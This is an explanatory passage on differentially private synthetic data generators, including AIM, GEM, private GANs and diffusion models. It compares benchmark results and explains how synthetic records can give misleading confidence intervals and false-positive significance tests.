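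In the sixth step, AIM checks how far the refit moved the marginal it has just measured. If the change is smaller than the error expected from noise, AIM halves $\sigma$ and doubles $\varepsilon'$, so the next round uses four times as much of the privacy budget. In the first round the table moved by about 162,500, far above the threshold of 135, so the noise stays the same. By the third round the model fits both listed tables about as well as this noise level allows, so another measurement usually changes little and AIM reduces the noise. Once the remaining budget is too small for two more rounds, AIM uses all of it in one. It therefore normally finishes in far fewer than 64 rounds, and the hospital does not have to choose the number.

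On larger tables, memory also limits which marginals AIM can measure. Private-PGM's model can become very large when the measured marginals overlap in complicated ways, so AIM skips any candidate that would push the model past a size limit. This limit grows in proportion to the privacy budget used, up to 80 megabytes. On a table of 305,119 fire-department calls with 15 columns, a run at epsilon 1 took nine hours. Raising the maximum to 1.28 gigabytes lowered the error by about 13 percent, but the run took seven days.

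### Choosing marginals without a workload

McKenna, Miklau and Sheldon developed MST (short for "maximum spanning tree") as a version of their contest entry that needs no public data. It measures each column on its own, then picks the most strongly related pairs that connect all the columns in a tree, so four columns need three pairs.

In the patient table, age and diagnosis are the most closely related pair, so MST would almost certainly measure them. It must then link readmission to either diagnosis or age. These two options tie exactly, so the randomness in the private selection decides between them. If MST links readmission to age, the synthetic readmission rate for heart failure is 56 percent instead of 67. The answer to the researchers' main question would therefore depend on a random choice that a workload would have settled.

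Using a workload does not guarantee better data, however. McKenna and colleagues compared AIM with earlier methods on six datasets and found that the best earlier method was usually PrivMRF, which ignores the workload. PrivMRF beat the older workload-based methods even when the workload contained only marginals involving one target column. Those workload-based methods chose their measurements less carefully, for example by ignoring how much noise a large table would need.

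AIM's advantage over PrivMRF depended on the workload. Its error was lower by an average factor of 1.3 when the workload was all three-column marginals, 1.4 when every marginal had to include the target column, and 2 when the workload concentrated on a few columns. These results are consistent with a workload helping most when the researchers' interests are narrow, although AIM and PrivMRF also differ in other ways.

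### Questions left off the list

In the AIM example, the chosen analysis did not include sex, so AIM never measured it, and the model assigns each synthetic patient a sex at random with equal probability. Half of the real patients happen to be women, so that count comes out right. But in the real data 25 percent of women and 50 percent of men return to hospital, while in the synthetic data both rates are 37.5 percent. A general-purpose method such as MST would have linked sex to at least one other column.

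Age and readmission were both on the list, but not in the same table. The synthetic data therefore links them only through diagnosis, which makes the relationship weaker than in the real data. The real readmission rates are 33 percent for patients aged 40 to 64 and 67 percent for older patients, while the synthetic rates are 44 and 56 percent. An analyst could not tell from the synthetic file that the real gap is three times as wide.

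The hospital can use AIM's noisy outputs to compute, with no further privacy loss, an upper bound on the error of every marginal that is in the workload or contained in a workload marginal. In a test on the fire data at epsilon 10, the 95 percent bounds held for all of these marginals, but they were loose. The median ratio of bound to true error was 4.4 for marginals that AIM had measured and 8.3 for the others. McKenna and colleagues give no bound for anything else, so an analyst who asks about sex gets a number without a margin of error.

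### From a regression to its marginals

Researchers rarely think of their work as a list of marginals, so someone has to translate. For a linear regression the translation is exact. If $X$ is the matrix of predictors, with a row for each patient, and $y$ is the column of outcomes, the estimated coefficients are

$$\hat{\beta} = (X^TX)^{-1}X^Ty.$$

Each entry of $X^TX$ and $X^Ty$ is a sum of products of two columns' values, so the two-column marginals determine it. For yes/no columns, the sum is the number of patients with a "yes" in both.

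Suppose the researchers regress readmission on heart failure and on being 65 or over. They need the number of patients with heart failure, the number of older patients and the number readmitted, as well as the overlap of each pair. In the real table both coefficients are 0.32, so each factor raises the probability of readmission by 32 percentage points when the other stays fixed. Two of the three overlaps come from marginals on the earlier list, but the number of older patients who were readmitted does not. As a result, leaving noise aside, the coefficients in AIM's synthetic data are 0.42 for heart failure and 0.09 for age, and an analyst would conclude that age hardly matters once the diagnosis is known. If the hospital adds age by readmission to the workload, both coefficients are correct.

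Ferrando and Sheldon tested this approach on four public datasets, with epsilon between 0.05 and 2. They gave AIM all two-column marginals as its workload and computed the regression from its noisy tables. On three datasets, the predictions were clearly better than those of AdaSSP, a leading private method that adds noise to $X^TX$ and $X^Ty$ directly. On the fourth, which covers Californian incomes, the two methods were about equal. Regressions on synthetic records drawn from the same AIM model did almost exactly as well as those computed from the tables.

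Logistic regression, the usual choice for a yes/no outcome, cannot be fitted exactly from a short list of sums. Ferrando and Sheldon replaced its loss function with a quadratic that follows it closely between −6 and 6, so the same two-column marginals are enough. The result generally matched or beat a standard private method, most clearly at small epsilon. AIM accepts only columns with a limited number of values, so a measurement such as blood pressure must be binned first, and the regression then runs on the binned values.

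### A generator network without a discriminator

*Iterative Methods for Private Synthetic Data* (Liu, Vietri and Wu, 2021) introduces GEM, which keeps the generator of a GAN and removes the discriminator. Much like AIM, GEM chooses questions that its current synthetic data answers badly and measures the real answers with noise, but it uses a neural network in place of Private-PGM's model. The network is trained only on these noisy answers, so training is post-processing and can run for as long as the hospital likes without further privacy loss.

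For each random input $z$, the network outputs a probability for every value of every column. GEM computes the share of patients in a cell of a marginal by multiplying the probabilities of that cell's values and averaging the product over many inputs. Suppose one input gives heart failure a probability of 0.9 and readmission 0.7, and another gives both 0.1. The share of readmitted heart-failure patients is then $(0.63 + 0.01)/2 = 0.32$. The columns are independent for each input, but averaging over inputs links them. If they were independent overall, the share would be $0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.20$.

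If the noisy measurement was 0.25, this answer adds 0.07 to the loss, which is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_i |q_i(P_\theta) - \tilde{a}_i|,$$

where $\tilde{a}_i$ is the noisy answer to question $i$ and $q_i(P_\theta)$ is the network's answer. The products are smooth functions of the network's parameters $\theta$, so ordinary gradient descent can reduce the loss. The hospital's list thus takes the place of the discriminator, and the objective states which statistics matter.

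In Liu and colleagues' tests, GEM had lower errors than the other methods they could run on full-sized tables. But McKenna and colleagues point out that Liu's team tuned GEM on the private data for each dataset and epsilon. With default settings, GEM's average error on all three-column marginals was 2.3 times AIM's.

*GEM+* (Maddock, Cormode and colleagues, 2025) combines AIM's selection and pacing with GEM's network. The team tested it on 2.5 million rows of online advertising data. With 30 columns at epsilon 1, the average error on the workload was 0.057 for GEM+, 0.090 for AIM and 0.261 for a tuned version of GEM. Little of the improvement over GEM came from AIM's selection and the related changes, which by themselves lowered the error only to 0.254. The error fell to 0.101 when the team stopped averaging the networks from the later rounds, and most of the remaining gain came from a larger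 batch of random inputs.

The main advantage of GEM+'s network over AIM is that it can handle wider tables. With 60 columns, AIM took 129 hours and GEM+ took 32. With more than 60, AIM ran out of memory or time, while GEM+ handled 120 columns in 41 hours. AIM was more accurate at an epsilon of 0.1 or less, so a hospital with a narrow table and a strict privacy budget has little reason to prefer the network.

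### Giving the discriminator a prediction task

A GAN that keeps its discriminator can still be trained for a chosen task. In an *auxiliary classifier GAN* (AC-GAN), the discriminator has a second output that predicts each record's label, and both networks are trained to make that prediction accurate. The generator therefore learns to make records whose labels a classifier can predict. In Torkzadehmahani and colleagues' DP-CGAN, the discriminator instead receives the label as an input.

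Developers of private image GANs commonly judge them by a chosen task such as classification. *DPAF* (2023) describes a private GAN that makes images for a requested label and adds noise to combined image features inside the discriminator. At epsilon 1, the GAN improved the accuracy of gender classification on celebrity photographs by 14.57 percent over the best earlier method. That result covers only gender and does not show whether the images preserve age or hair colour.

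### The SPRINT blood pressure trial

Beaulieu-Jones, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Privacy-Preserving Generative Deep Neural Networks Support Clinical Data Sharing*, trained an early private AC-GAN on medical data from SPRINT. This trial assigned people with high blood pressure to either intensive treatment, with a systolic target below 120, or standard treatment, with a target below 140. They used the 6,502 participants with complete records for the first 12 visits, training on 6,000 and holding back 502. Each record contained two blood pressure readings and the number of medications for each visit, 36 numbers in all, and was labeled with the participant's treatment group.

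The team trained the discriminator with DP-SGD, using an epsilon of 3.5 and a delta below 1 in 100,000. Because the last generator in a noisy run is not necessarily the best, they saved generators along the way and drew synthetic patients from several of them. They selected the generators by comparing, with added noise, how well classifiers trained on each one's patients could tell the two treatment groups apart. Each selected generator added 0.05 to epsilon, for a total of 0.5, which brought the overall epsilon to 4.

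The synthetic patients resembled the real ones in several respects. When a patient's blood pressure was above target, doctors added a medication 15.51 percent of the time in the private synthetic data and 15.14 percent in the trial. Three clinicians rated patients for realism from 0 to 10 without knowing which were real. Synthetic patients averaged 5.18 and real ones 5.26. The pattern of correlations between visits was also similar, though noisier than in data from the same GAN trained without differential privacy.

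Classifiers trained on the private synthetic patients could predict the treatment group of the 502 real patients, and they relied on much the same measurements as classifiers trained on real data. The team expected the noise to reduce accuracy somewhat. In a second test, which used intensive-care records to predict heart failure from repeated vital signs, classifiers trained on private synthetic patients did about as well as those trained on real ones.

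The SPRINT test favours this GAN because the discriminator learned to guess the treatment group, and the tasks used to select the generators and judge the result also predicted it. Nobody needs to predict a group that the trial assigned at random, and the synthetic table does not include heart attacks or strokes, so it cannot show whether intensive treatment works. Training the generator to make the groups recognisable may also exaggerate the difference between them. The clinicians assigned 82.7 percent of synthetic patients to the right group but only 76.7 percent of real ones. With 150 judgments on each side, that gap could easily be chance, but it is in the direction one would expect from this training.

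### Reweighting the records of a finished GAN

In *Private Post-GAN Boosting*, Neunhoeffer, Wu and Dwork (2020) built on the idea of mixing several saved generators and proposed a way to improve any private GAN whose discriminators are also private. The method draws a pool of records from all the saved generators and gives them equal weights. In each round, it uses the exponential mechanism to find the saved discriminator that best separates the real data from the weighted pool. It then multiplies the weight of each record $b$ by $e^{\eta D(b)}$, where $D(b)$ is that discriminator's estimate that $b$ is real and $\eta$ is a small step size. Over the rounds, records with higher estimates gain weight relative to the rest.

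Only the search for the best discriminator uses the real data. One patient out of $n$ changes a discriminator's score by at most $1/n$, so the search uses little of the privacy budget, and Neunhoeffer and colleagues reserved 80 to 90 percent of the budget for training the GAN. The method suits a DPGAN but not GS-WGAN, because the hospital must not use GS-WGAN's discriminators in later steps.

On 1940 census records of 39,660 Californians at epsilon 1, the last generator got the distribution of race badly wrong. Its total variation distance, the share of records that would have to change category to match the real data, was 0.58. Boosting lowered the distance to 0.22, and also using the average of the chosen discriminators to filter out implausible records lowered it to 0.13. But the filtered table as a whole was the easiest of the three to tell from the real one, slightly easier than the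 last generator's output.

They also synthesised records of 891 *Titanic* passengers at epsilon 2 and trained models to predict who survived. Logistic regression correctly classified 56.6 percent of real test passengers when trained on data from the last generator, 64.0 percent after boosting and 76.4 percent when trained on real data. For random forests, boosting alone did not help (48.1 percent against 48.7), but adding the filter raised accuracy to 62.8 percent. More than 60 percent of the passengers died, so even the better models trained on synthetic data were little more accurate than predicting that everyone died.

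Boosting takes no list of statistics from the user. It corrects whatever the saved discriminators can detect, so a link that none of them learned stays wrong. Wang, Sudalairaj and colleagues (2023), in *Post-processing Private Synthetic Data for Improving Utility on Selected Measures*, do let the user choose. Their method measures the listed statistics on the real data with noise, then finds the smallest change in the records' weights that brings the synthetic file into line. The weight of a record $x$ turns out to be proportional to

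$$\exp\Big(-\sum_k \lambda_k\,(q_k(x) - a_k)\Big),$$

where $q_k(x)$ is the record's contribution to statistic $k$, $a_k$ is the noisy answer and $\lambda_k$ is a number that the program has to find. There is one $\lambda_k$ per statistic, however many columns the table has. On 307,511 loan records with 104 columns, the calculation took about four minutes. The method works on the output of any generator, and its epsilon adds to the generator's.

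To get the readmission rate for heart failure right, the hospital has to list both the readmitted heart-failure patients and the heart-failure total, because the rate is the ratio of the two. Suppose a GAN's file has the right share of heart-failure patients, 37.5 percent, but only 12 percent of all its patients are readmitted heart-failure cases, when the true figure is 25 percent. The file's readmission rate for heart failure is then 32 percent, when the true rate is 67 percent. If the hospital lists only the share of readmitted heart-failure cases, each such record gets about 2.4 times the weight of the others, and that share rises to 25 percent. But the reweighting also raises the share of heart-failure patients to about 47 percent, so the readmission rate rises only to 53 percent.

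Reweighting also cannot create kinds of records that the file lacks. Liu and colleagues ran into this limit when they tried to approximate Pennsylvania's 2018 census survey data by reweighting public records from California. No set of weights could match every listed statistic to within 10 percentage points. GEM made better use of the same public data because it trained its network on California and then adjusted the network instead of reweighting records. At epsilon 1, its largest error was about a ninth of the reweighting method's. Likewise, if mode collapse has removed a rare disease from a GAN's output, the hospital needs a new generator because there are no records of the disease to reweight.

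### Adding rules from outside the data

Some requirements come from medical knowledge instead of statistics. For example, a synthetic patient should not take two drugs that are dangerous together. Kotal and Joshi (2025), in *Differentially Private Synthetic Data Generation Using Context-Aware GANs*, encode such rules in a *constraint matrix*, with 1 for each permitted combination of values and 0 for each forbidden one. Their ContextGAN adds a term to the discriminator's loss for whether each synthetic record follows these rules, and trains the discriminator with DP-SGD.

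On six tables from medicine, network security and finance, its records were on average about as close to the real data as those of the non-private CTGAN, and much closer than PATE-GAN's. Kotal and Joshi do not state the epsilon behind these results, so the strength of the privacy guarantee is unclear. They also do not report how often the GAN's records break the rules it was designed to follow. In the published formulas, the rule term depends only on the artificial record and not on the discriminator's parameters, so it does not affect the discriminator's gradient. The generator's loss does not include the term. If the program follows these formulas, neither network can learn the rules from that term.

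When the rules are public, a simpler method is for the hospital to generate more records than it needs and delete those that break a rule. This is post-processing, and it removes every forbidden combination. But doctors do sometimes prescribe two drugs that should not go together, and a researcher who wanted to count those errors would find none in the file.

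## How GAN data compares with other private generators

NIST's contests were an early public test of private GANs. Boob and colleagues won one for written proposals, but GANs did less well once teams had to produce data. *Benchmarking Differentially Private Tabular Data Synthesis* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists PrivBayes, MST and DPSyn as the strongest methods in the 2018 and 2020 contests. All three build records from noisy marginals. A GAN entered in 2018 performed poorly. Tao and colleagues found in a 2021 benchmark of private generators for tables that GANs failed to preserve even the counts in single columns.

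### The 2025 benchmark for tables

Chen, Li and colleagues tested eight generators on five public tables of 38,000 to 135,000 rows, at epsilons of 0.2, 1 and 5. Every method got the same preparation, which cut numerical columns into bins and merged rare categories. The team then trained four kinds of classifier on the synthetic rows and tested them on real ones. They scored the classifiers by F1, which is high only if a classifier finds most of the true cases and raises few false alarms. These are the average scores at epsilon 1 for five of the generators:

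| Training data | Income (10 columns) | Employment (17) | Bank marketing (16) | Particle physics (28) | Loans (42) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| real rows | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| AIM | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| PrivMRF | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| GEM | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| DP-MERF | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.18 |
| TabDDPM | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.35 | 0.24 |

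AIM and PrivMRF, both marginal-based, had the best results throughout. Even at epsilon 0.2, AIM's scores were at most 0.04 lower than these. Both methods were also slow. With a binning method that produced fewer, wider bins, AIM took 690 minutes on the particle physics table instead of 18, probably because the marginals were smaller and AIM could measure many more of them.

Chen, Li and colleagues left GANs with a discriminator out of their benchmark because such GANs had performed poorly in earlier work. They call GEM and DP-MERF "GAN-based", but neither has a discriminator. GEM trains its generator on noisy marginals, and DP-MERF trains its generator to match a single noisy summary of the whole table. The comparison also didn't test Bie and colleagues' remedy of extra discriminator steps, so the evidence against using GANs for tables still comes from older versions of them.

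TabDDPM, a diffusion model, is the closest substitute because it also learns from individual rows through DP-SGD. Without privacy, it is among the best generators for tables, but with DP-SGD its training loss never settled. The team suspects that tables are poorly suited to this kind of training because they depend on exact values, while images can tolerate small errors.

Another of their experiments suggests that the generator network is not the weak part. They gave several methods the same noisy marginals and compared only how well each turned them into records. On the two smaller census tables, GEM's neural network did about as well as Private-PGM, the program AIM uses. A neural network can therefore produce good tables when it learns from noisy statistics, whereas a private GAN's generator learns from a discriminator that noise has weakened.

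Marginal-based methods can also produce data that trains poor classifiers. On the loan table, PrivSyn, which adjusts its records to fit one marginal at a time, matched three-column counts as closely as AIM did, with an average error of 0.005. But classifiers trained on PrivSyn's data scored only 0.26, compared with 0.52 for AIM.

The benchmark also excludes language models, because their vast public training data would make the comparison uneven. Ponomareva and colleagues discuss using language models to generate tables in their 2026 survey, but write that methods which select, measure and estimate still dominate the field.

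### Classifiers that look accurate and fair

*Assessment of Differentially Private Synthetic Data for Utility and Fairness* compares four marginal-based generators with four GANs on the census table Adult (32,561 rows) and on COMPAS, a table of 7,214 criminal defendants. Pereira and colleagues used epsilons from 0.5 to 10, trained logistic regressions on the synthetic rows, and averaged the results over ten rounds. In their summary of results at the larger epsilons, the marginal-based methods gave an AUC between 0.662 and 0.684, compared with 0.684 for real data. The AUC for the GANs was mostly near 0.5, which is chance, and a larger epsilon did not reliably raise it.

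The accuracy figures for Adult, where the task is to predict who has a high income, look better for some of the GANs than they should. At epsilon 5:

| Training data | Accuracy for women | Accuracy for men | Men's lead in predicted high incomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| real rows | 92.4% | 80.4% | 18.9 points |
| AIM | 91.9% | 79.4% | 19.3 points |
| PATE-GAN | 89.2% | 69.5% | 0.0 points |
| DPGAN | 73.3% | 58.5% | 34.6 points |

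In the real data, 10.9 percent of women and 30.3 percent of men have high incomes, so a classifier that predicts a low income for everybody is right about 89.1 percent of women and 69.7 percent of men. The classifier trained on PATE-GAN's rows had almost exactly these scores because it predicted hardly any high incomes. This also made it seem perfectly fair, since it treated men and women alike. The classifier trained on DPGAN's rows exaggerated the real gap, predicting high incomes for 54.5 percent of men and 19.9 percent of women.

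Pereira and colleagues found no consistent extra loss of accuracy for the disadvantaged groups. With AIM, accuracy fell by half a percentage point for women and one point for men. But women make up about a third of the Adult dataset, so this result is weak evidence about small groups.

### Predicting lung cancer

PATE-GAN did much better in a medical study. In *Synthetic data for privacy-preserving clinical risk prediction*, Qian, Callender and colleagues (2024) used records of 216,714 current and former smokers from UK Biobank, a large British health study. They trained generators on 80 percent of the records, with 26 candidate variables and epsilon set to 1, then fitted a standard survival model to the synthetic records to predict lung cancer within five years. They tested the model on the remaining real records using the *C-index*, which is 0.5 for guessing and is roughly the chance that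 the model assigns the higher risk to whichever of two people develops cancer first.

The model scored 0.823 when trained on real data, 0.742 when trained on PATE-GAN's data and 0.386 when trained on DPGAN's, which is worse than guessing. It scored 0.698 when trained on data from ADS-GAN, which penalises artificial records that lie too close to real ones but is not differentially private.

PATE-GAN also roughly preserved most single-column counts in this study. In its data, 95.5 percent of people were white and 2.8 percent had chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, compared with 96.5 and 3.1 percent in the real data. In DPGAN's data, only five of 173,371 people were white, and nearly everyone had the lung disease.

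PATE-GAN's data was less dependable for deciding which variables matter. About four in ten of the variables that were statistically significant in the synthetic data were not significant in the real data. Private synthetic data can produce false positives of this kind. DPGAN's data, despite its implausible patients, was good enough for choosing the settings of a neural network that Qian and colleagues then trained on real data. Those settings improved the network's C-index by 0.023, slightly more than the settings chosen with the other two generators' data.

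The study is the best evidence here for a private GAN on tabular data, but it has several weaknesses. It includes no marginal-based method for comparison. The team tried PrivBayes, which could not handle a dataset of that size, but did not report trying AIM, which ran on a dataset with 42 columns and 134,658 rows in the 2025 benchmark. The team also pooled the output of ten generators for each method and did not state whether the epsilon of 1 covers all ten. If it does not, the total epsilon could be as high as 10. One of the researchers, Mihaela van der Schaar, also helped to develop PATE-GAN and ADS-GAN.

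### Rows, columns and tasks

Dataset size may partly explain why PATE-GAN's two results differ. Pereira and colleagues attribute the GANs' failure partly to small datasets. With one teacher per thousand records, as in the original PATE-GAN experiments, their COMPAS training set would support about six teachers and the UK Biobank set 173. Six teachers cannot produce a majority large enough to outweigh the noise, but 173 often can. The two studies also used different software and tasks, so the number of teachers is only a plausible explanation.

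Marginal-based methods do worse as the number of columns grows. A table with 10 columns has 45 pairs of columns, and one with 42 has 861, but the same privacy budget has to cover them all. In the 2025 benchmark at epsilon 1, the total variation distance between AIM's two-column marginals and those of held-out real rows was 0.06 on the 10-column income table and 0.32 on the 42-column loan table. For real training rows, the distances were 0.05 and 0.10. The loan classifiers were hardly affected, since predicting one column does not require every pair to be accurate.

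Neither DP-SGD nor teacher voting divides its privacy budget among columns. Ganev, Xu and De Cristofaro reported in 2024 that marginal-based methods struggle with wide tables when training time is limited, while neural generators can benefit from extra columns. They also reported that PATE-GAN did well at classification on such tables. A hospital with a very wide table therefore has a reason to try a neural generator, though not necessarily a GAN, since GEM+ handled 120 columns without a discriminator.

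The best method also depends on the task. Methods that measure two or three columns directly tend to do better on statistics about those columns and on predictions that depend on them. Marginals fail when the important structure spans many columns at once, as in the bracket sequences where the private transformer DP-TBART beat AIM. DP-TBART is *autoregressive*: each value it generates depends on all the earlier ones in the row, so it can in principle learn a rule that links distant columns. Images also have structure that spans many columns. A 28-by-28 picture of a digit has 784 columns, one per pixel, and 306,936 pairs of columns, but any one pair gives little information about whether the picture shows a 3 or an 8.

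### Why small groups lose the most accuracy

In the hospital's 20-column table, measuring all the two-way marginals added noise of about 31 to each count. A researcher wants the readmission rate for a diagnosis, and the true rate is 20 percent.

| Patients with the diagnosis | Error from privacy noise | Ordinary sampling error |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 0.13 points | 0.28 points |
| 200 | 13 points | 2.8 points |

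In the large group, privacy noise matters less than sampling error, the chance variation in which patients fell ill. In the group a hundredth the size, sampling error is ten times larger, but the error from privacy noise is a hundred times larger. That noise can turn a rate of 20 percent into anything from almost zero to a third or more.

Preparing the data can remove a small group before the generator starts. In columns with more than 100 different values, the 2025 benchmark by default merges every category with less than 0.2 percent of the rows into one "rare" category. A hospital with 200,000 patients and 500 diagnosis codes would lose every diagnosis with fewer than 400 patients. Merging makes the algorithms faster, and it barely affects the average error because so few patients are involved.

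A GAN has a similar problem during training. If 100 of the 200,000 patients have a disease and the discriminator trains on batches of 128 patients, only about one batch in 16 includes any of the 100. Even then, the noise and the other patients' gradients can obscure that patient's gradient. The generator can reach a good average loss without ever producing a patient with the disease. A larger epsilon reduces the noise but doesn't make these patients any less rare in the training data.

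Private generators differ in whether they also widen the gaps between larger groups. Earlier work cited by Pereira and colleagues found that GAN data made classifiers more biased, while PrivBayes data made them less biased.

### Images: GANs against diffusion models

The case for GANs is stronger with images, where marginals are of little use, but diffusion models have overtaken GANs there. In *DPImageBench*, Gong, Li and colleagues (2025) compared twelve private methods on seven image datasets, using generators of similar size for the GANs and the diffusion models. They trained classifiers on the synthetic images and tested them on real ones.

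Many earlier papers picked the best version of each classifier by its score on the real test images, which breaches privacy and inflates the result. Gong, Li and colleagues instead scored the versions on a separate set of real images and added noise to the scores before picking one. At epsilon 1, this lowered accuracy by an average of 1.3 points.

The table gives accuracy in percent at epsilon 10. CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs of ten kinds of object, the CelebA task is to recognise gender from faces, and Camelyon contains images of lymph node tissue with and without cancer.

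| Generator | Public images used | MNIST | FashionMNIST | CIFAR-10 | CelebA | Camelyon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GS-WGAN | no | 75.3 | 56.7 | 21.3 | 61.5 | 58.9 |
| DPGAN | no | 92.7 | 70.3 | 30.5 | 89.2 | 79.6 |
| DPDM (diffusion) | no | 97.7 | 85.6 | 36.8 | 91.8 | 79.5 |
| DP-FETA (diffusion) | no | 98.1 | 87.3 | 43.3 | 94.2 | 82.9 |
| PrivImage (diffusion) | yes | 97.8 | 87.1 | 78.4 | 92.0 | 82.9 |
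| DP-LoRA (diffusion) | yes | 97.1 | 83.8 | 77.2 | 92.0 | 87.0 |

Bie and colleagues' tuned DPGAN scored somewhat higher on MNIST, at 95.1 percent, but still below every diffusion model in the table. At epsilon 1 the results were closer, and DPGAN beat DPDM, the plain diffusion model, on three of the seven datasets: MNIST (92.4 against 89.2), CelebA (77.9 against 74.5) and Camelyon (83.2 against 80.6). DPGAN gained little from a larger privacy budget, and on FashionMNIST and Camelyon it did worse at epsilon 10 than at epsilon 1.

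A diffusion model trains a single network to predict the noise mixed into an image, so training doesn't require keeping two networks in balance. DPDM also trains on several noisy versions of each image in one step. This makes the gradient steadier without weakening the privacy guarantee, because each image still contributes only one clipped vector. DP-FETA makes early training easier by starting with noisy average images, which show rough outlines and colours, and then using individual ones.

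In the benchmark, DPGAN also produced a narrow range of fairly plausible images on CIFAR-10. Of its images, 67 percent closely resembled some real image, the highest share of any method, but only 1 percent of the real images had a close match among DPGAN's.

Larger images are also harder for private generators. When the CelebA face images went from 32 to 64 pixels across, the accuracy of gender classification with DPGAN's images fell from 89.2 to 61.8 percent, about the same as always guessing the more common gender. Accuracy with DPDM's images fell to 78.7 percent. At 128 pixels, the best method, a diffusion model pretrained on public images, reached 83.6 percent.

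Methods with simpler training signals do best at very strict privacy budgets. On FashionMNIST at epsilon 0.2, the top two methods were DP-Kernel and DP-MERF, at 71.2 and 70.6 percent. Both train a generator without a discriminator and add noise to a compact summary or to the loss, instead of to millions of gradient values.

### What pretraining on public images adds

Pretraining made the largest difference on CIFAR-10. DPDM scored 36.8 percent without it, while the same kind of model scored 70.1 percent after pretraining on ImageNet, a public collection of more than a million photographs. The model learns edges, textures and shapes from the public images without any loss of privacy, then needs the private ones only for adjustments. Pretraining did not help DPGAN, whose accuracy was 30.5 percent without it and 28.1 percent with it. Gong, Li and colleagues attribute this to GANs' difficulty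 in learning the public images in the first place.

The public images used for pretraining have to resemble the private ones. Pretraining the diffusion model on the 5 percent of ImageNet's categories that best matched CIFAR-10 raised accuracy to 78.9 percent, compared with 53.8 percent for a random 5 percent. PrivImage makes this selection privately by adding noise to a count of what the private images show, which uses some of the privacy budget.

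Private Evolution depends even more on public images resembling the private ones. Instead of training on the private images, it generates pictures with a public model and counts how many private images are closest to each picture. It adds noise to these counts, and the model then makes variations of the pictures with the highest noisy counts. At epsilon 10, its CIFAR-10 images had the best FID in the benchmark, 9.2, but a classifier trained on its MNIST digits reached only 32.7 percent accuracy. Public pretraining can even reduce accuracy. *From Easy to Hard++* (2026) presents FETA-Pro, which reached 97.3 percent on MNIST at epsilon 1 without public images, but only 95.3 percent with public pretraining.

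Adapting a very large public model brings back the problem of too much noise. In *DP-SAPF*, Gong, Li and colleagues (2026) adapted Stable Diffusion, a public image generator with about a billion parameters, to CIFAR-10 at epsilon 10. The usual approach trains small add-on matrices in all of the model's attention layers, which relate regions of the image and the text prompt to one another. With this approach, training collapsed and accuracy was 13.3 percent. Leaving out the middle layers, where the gradients were tiny compared with the noise, raised accuracy to 69.7 percent. DP-SAPF chooses which parts of the model to train automatically, by measuring the gradients with added noise and keeping the parts where they are largest. This gave 74.6 percent. The much smaller PrivImage model had scored 78.4 percent in the earlier benchmark, though under different test conditions.

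All of these methods assume that the public images need no privacy protection. Epsilon covers only the private images used for selection and fine-tuning, so if Mrs Jones's scan was already in the public collection, the guarantee does not limit what the model reveals from that copy. The *DP-SAPF* paper acknowledges that Stable Diffusion's training data may overlap with the test images it treats as private. Some of the gain on CIFAR-10 may therefore come from images that were already in the model's training data, and a hospital whose scans have never been online may not get the same improvement.

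## Significance tests and confidence intervals on private synthetic data

A researcher who estimates a readmission rate from synthetic records will usually also want a margin of error, or a test of whether two groups of patients really differ. Statistical software calculates these partly from the number of rows in the file. That works with real data, because each row adds information about another patient. But a hospital can generate as many synthetic rows as it likes without adding any information about its patients.

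### How extra rows create false certainty

Suppose a hospital has 500 patients, half of whom were readmitted within 30 days. It fits a private generator and publishes 50,000 synthetic records, half of them readmissions. An analyst who treats these records as real patients gets a standard error (the typical error of an estimate) of $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5/50{,}000}$, or 0.0022. The 95 percent confidence interval for the readmission rate then runs from 49.6 to 50.4 percent.

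Arnold and Neunhoeffer (2020), in *Really Useful Synthetic Data*, list three sources of error in such an estimate: chance in who ended up in the original data, error in fitting the generator, and privacy noise. With 500 patients, the sampling error alone is 0.0224. Suppose that the privacy noise has a standard deviation of 0.02, or 10 patients, which is roughly what a single count needs at epsilon 0.5, and that the generator makes no other mistakes. Independent errors add as squares, so the true standard error is

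$$\sqrt{0.0224^2 + 0.02^2 + 0.0022^2} \approx 0.030.$$

The true standard error is 0.030, about 13 times the analyst's figure, and the correct 95 percent interval runs from 44 to 56 percent. If the hospital repeated the whole process with new patients, the analyst's intervals would contain the true rate about 12 percent of the time instead of 95. Publishing a million synthetic rows would shrink the analyst's standard error to 0.0005 but leave the true one unchanged.

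### Significant differences between identical groups

*Does Differentially Private Synthetic Data Lead to Synthetic Discoveries?* (Montoya Perez, Movahedi and colleagues, 2024) measures how often private synthetic data leads to false discoveries, mainly using the Mann–Whitney U test, a common way to compare a measurement between two groups of patients. The test pairs each patient in the first group with each patient in the second and counts how often the patient from the first group has the lower value. The p-value is the probability of a count at least this lopsided if both groups come from the same distribution. Researchers usually call a result significant if the p-value is below 0.05, so when the distributions are the same, a valid test gives a false positive at most 5 percent of the time.

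The team drew both groups from the same bell curve, so every significant result was a false positive. They then generated private synthetic data and ran the test on it, repeating this 1,000 times for each setting. One of their five generators was a GAN, a version of GS-WGAN adapted for tables.

| Generator | Original records | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbed histogram | 50 to 20,000 | far above 5% below epsilon 5, but near 5% from epsilon 1 with 20,000 records |
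| Private-PGM | 50 to 20,000 | the same pattern |
| MWEM | 50 to 20,000 | above 5% even at epsilon 10 |
| GS-WGAN | 20,000 | very high, and rising with epsilon |
| Smoothed histogram | 20,000 | under control at every epsilon |

The perturbed histogram adds independent noise to the number of patients in each cell and sets negative counts to zero. With 500 patients spread over 200 cells, the average cell holds 2.5 people, and at epsilon 0.1 the noise is several times larger than that. The noise creates bumps in one group's histogram that are missing from the other's, and these affect the test result as if they were real differences between patients. In one example, the p-value was 0.90 in the original data and 0.00002 in the synthetic data. MWEM, which uses multiplicative weights, as Hardt and Rothblum's method does, has a similar problem.

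The GAN's false positives have a different cause from those in the hospital example. Its synthetic files had at most 1,000 rows, and its generator was trained on 20,000 records, so the row count barely overstated the certainty of the results. The generator must have made the two groups different. Montoya Perez and colleagues do not explain why a larger epsilon made the problem worse. They saved each generator at several points during a single training run, so a larger epsilon meant longer training rather than less noise per step. Longer training may have increased a difference that arose by chance. They tested only one GAN design, with settings taken largely from earlier papers.

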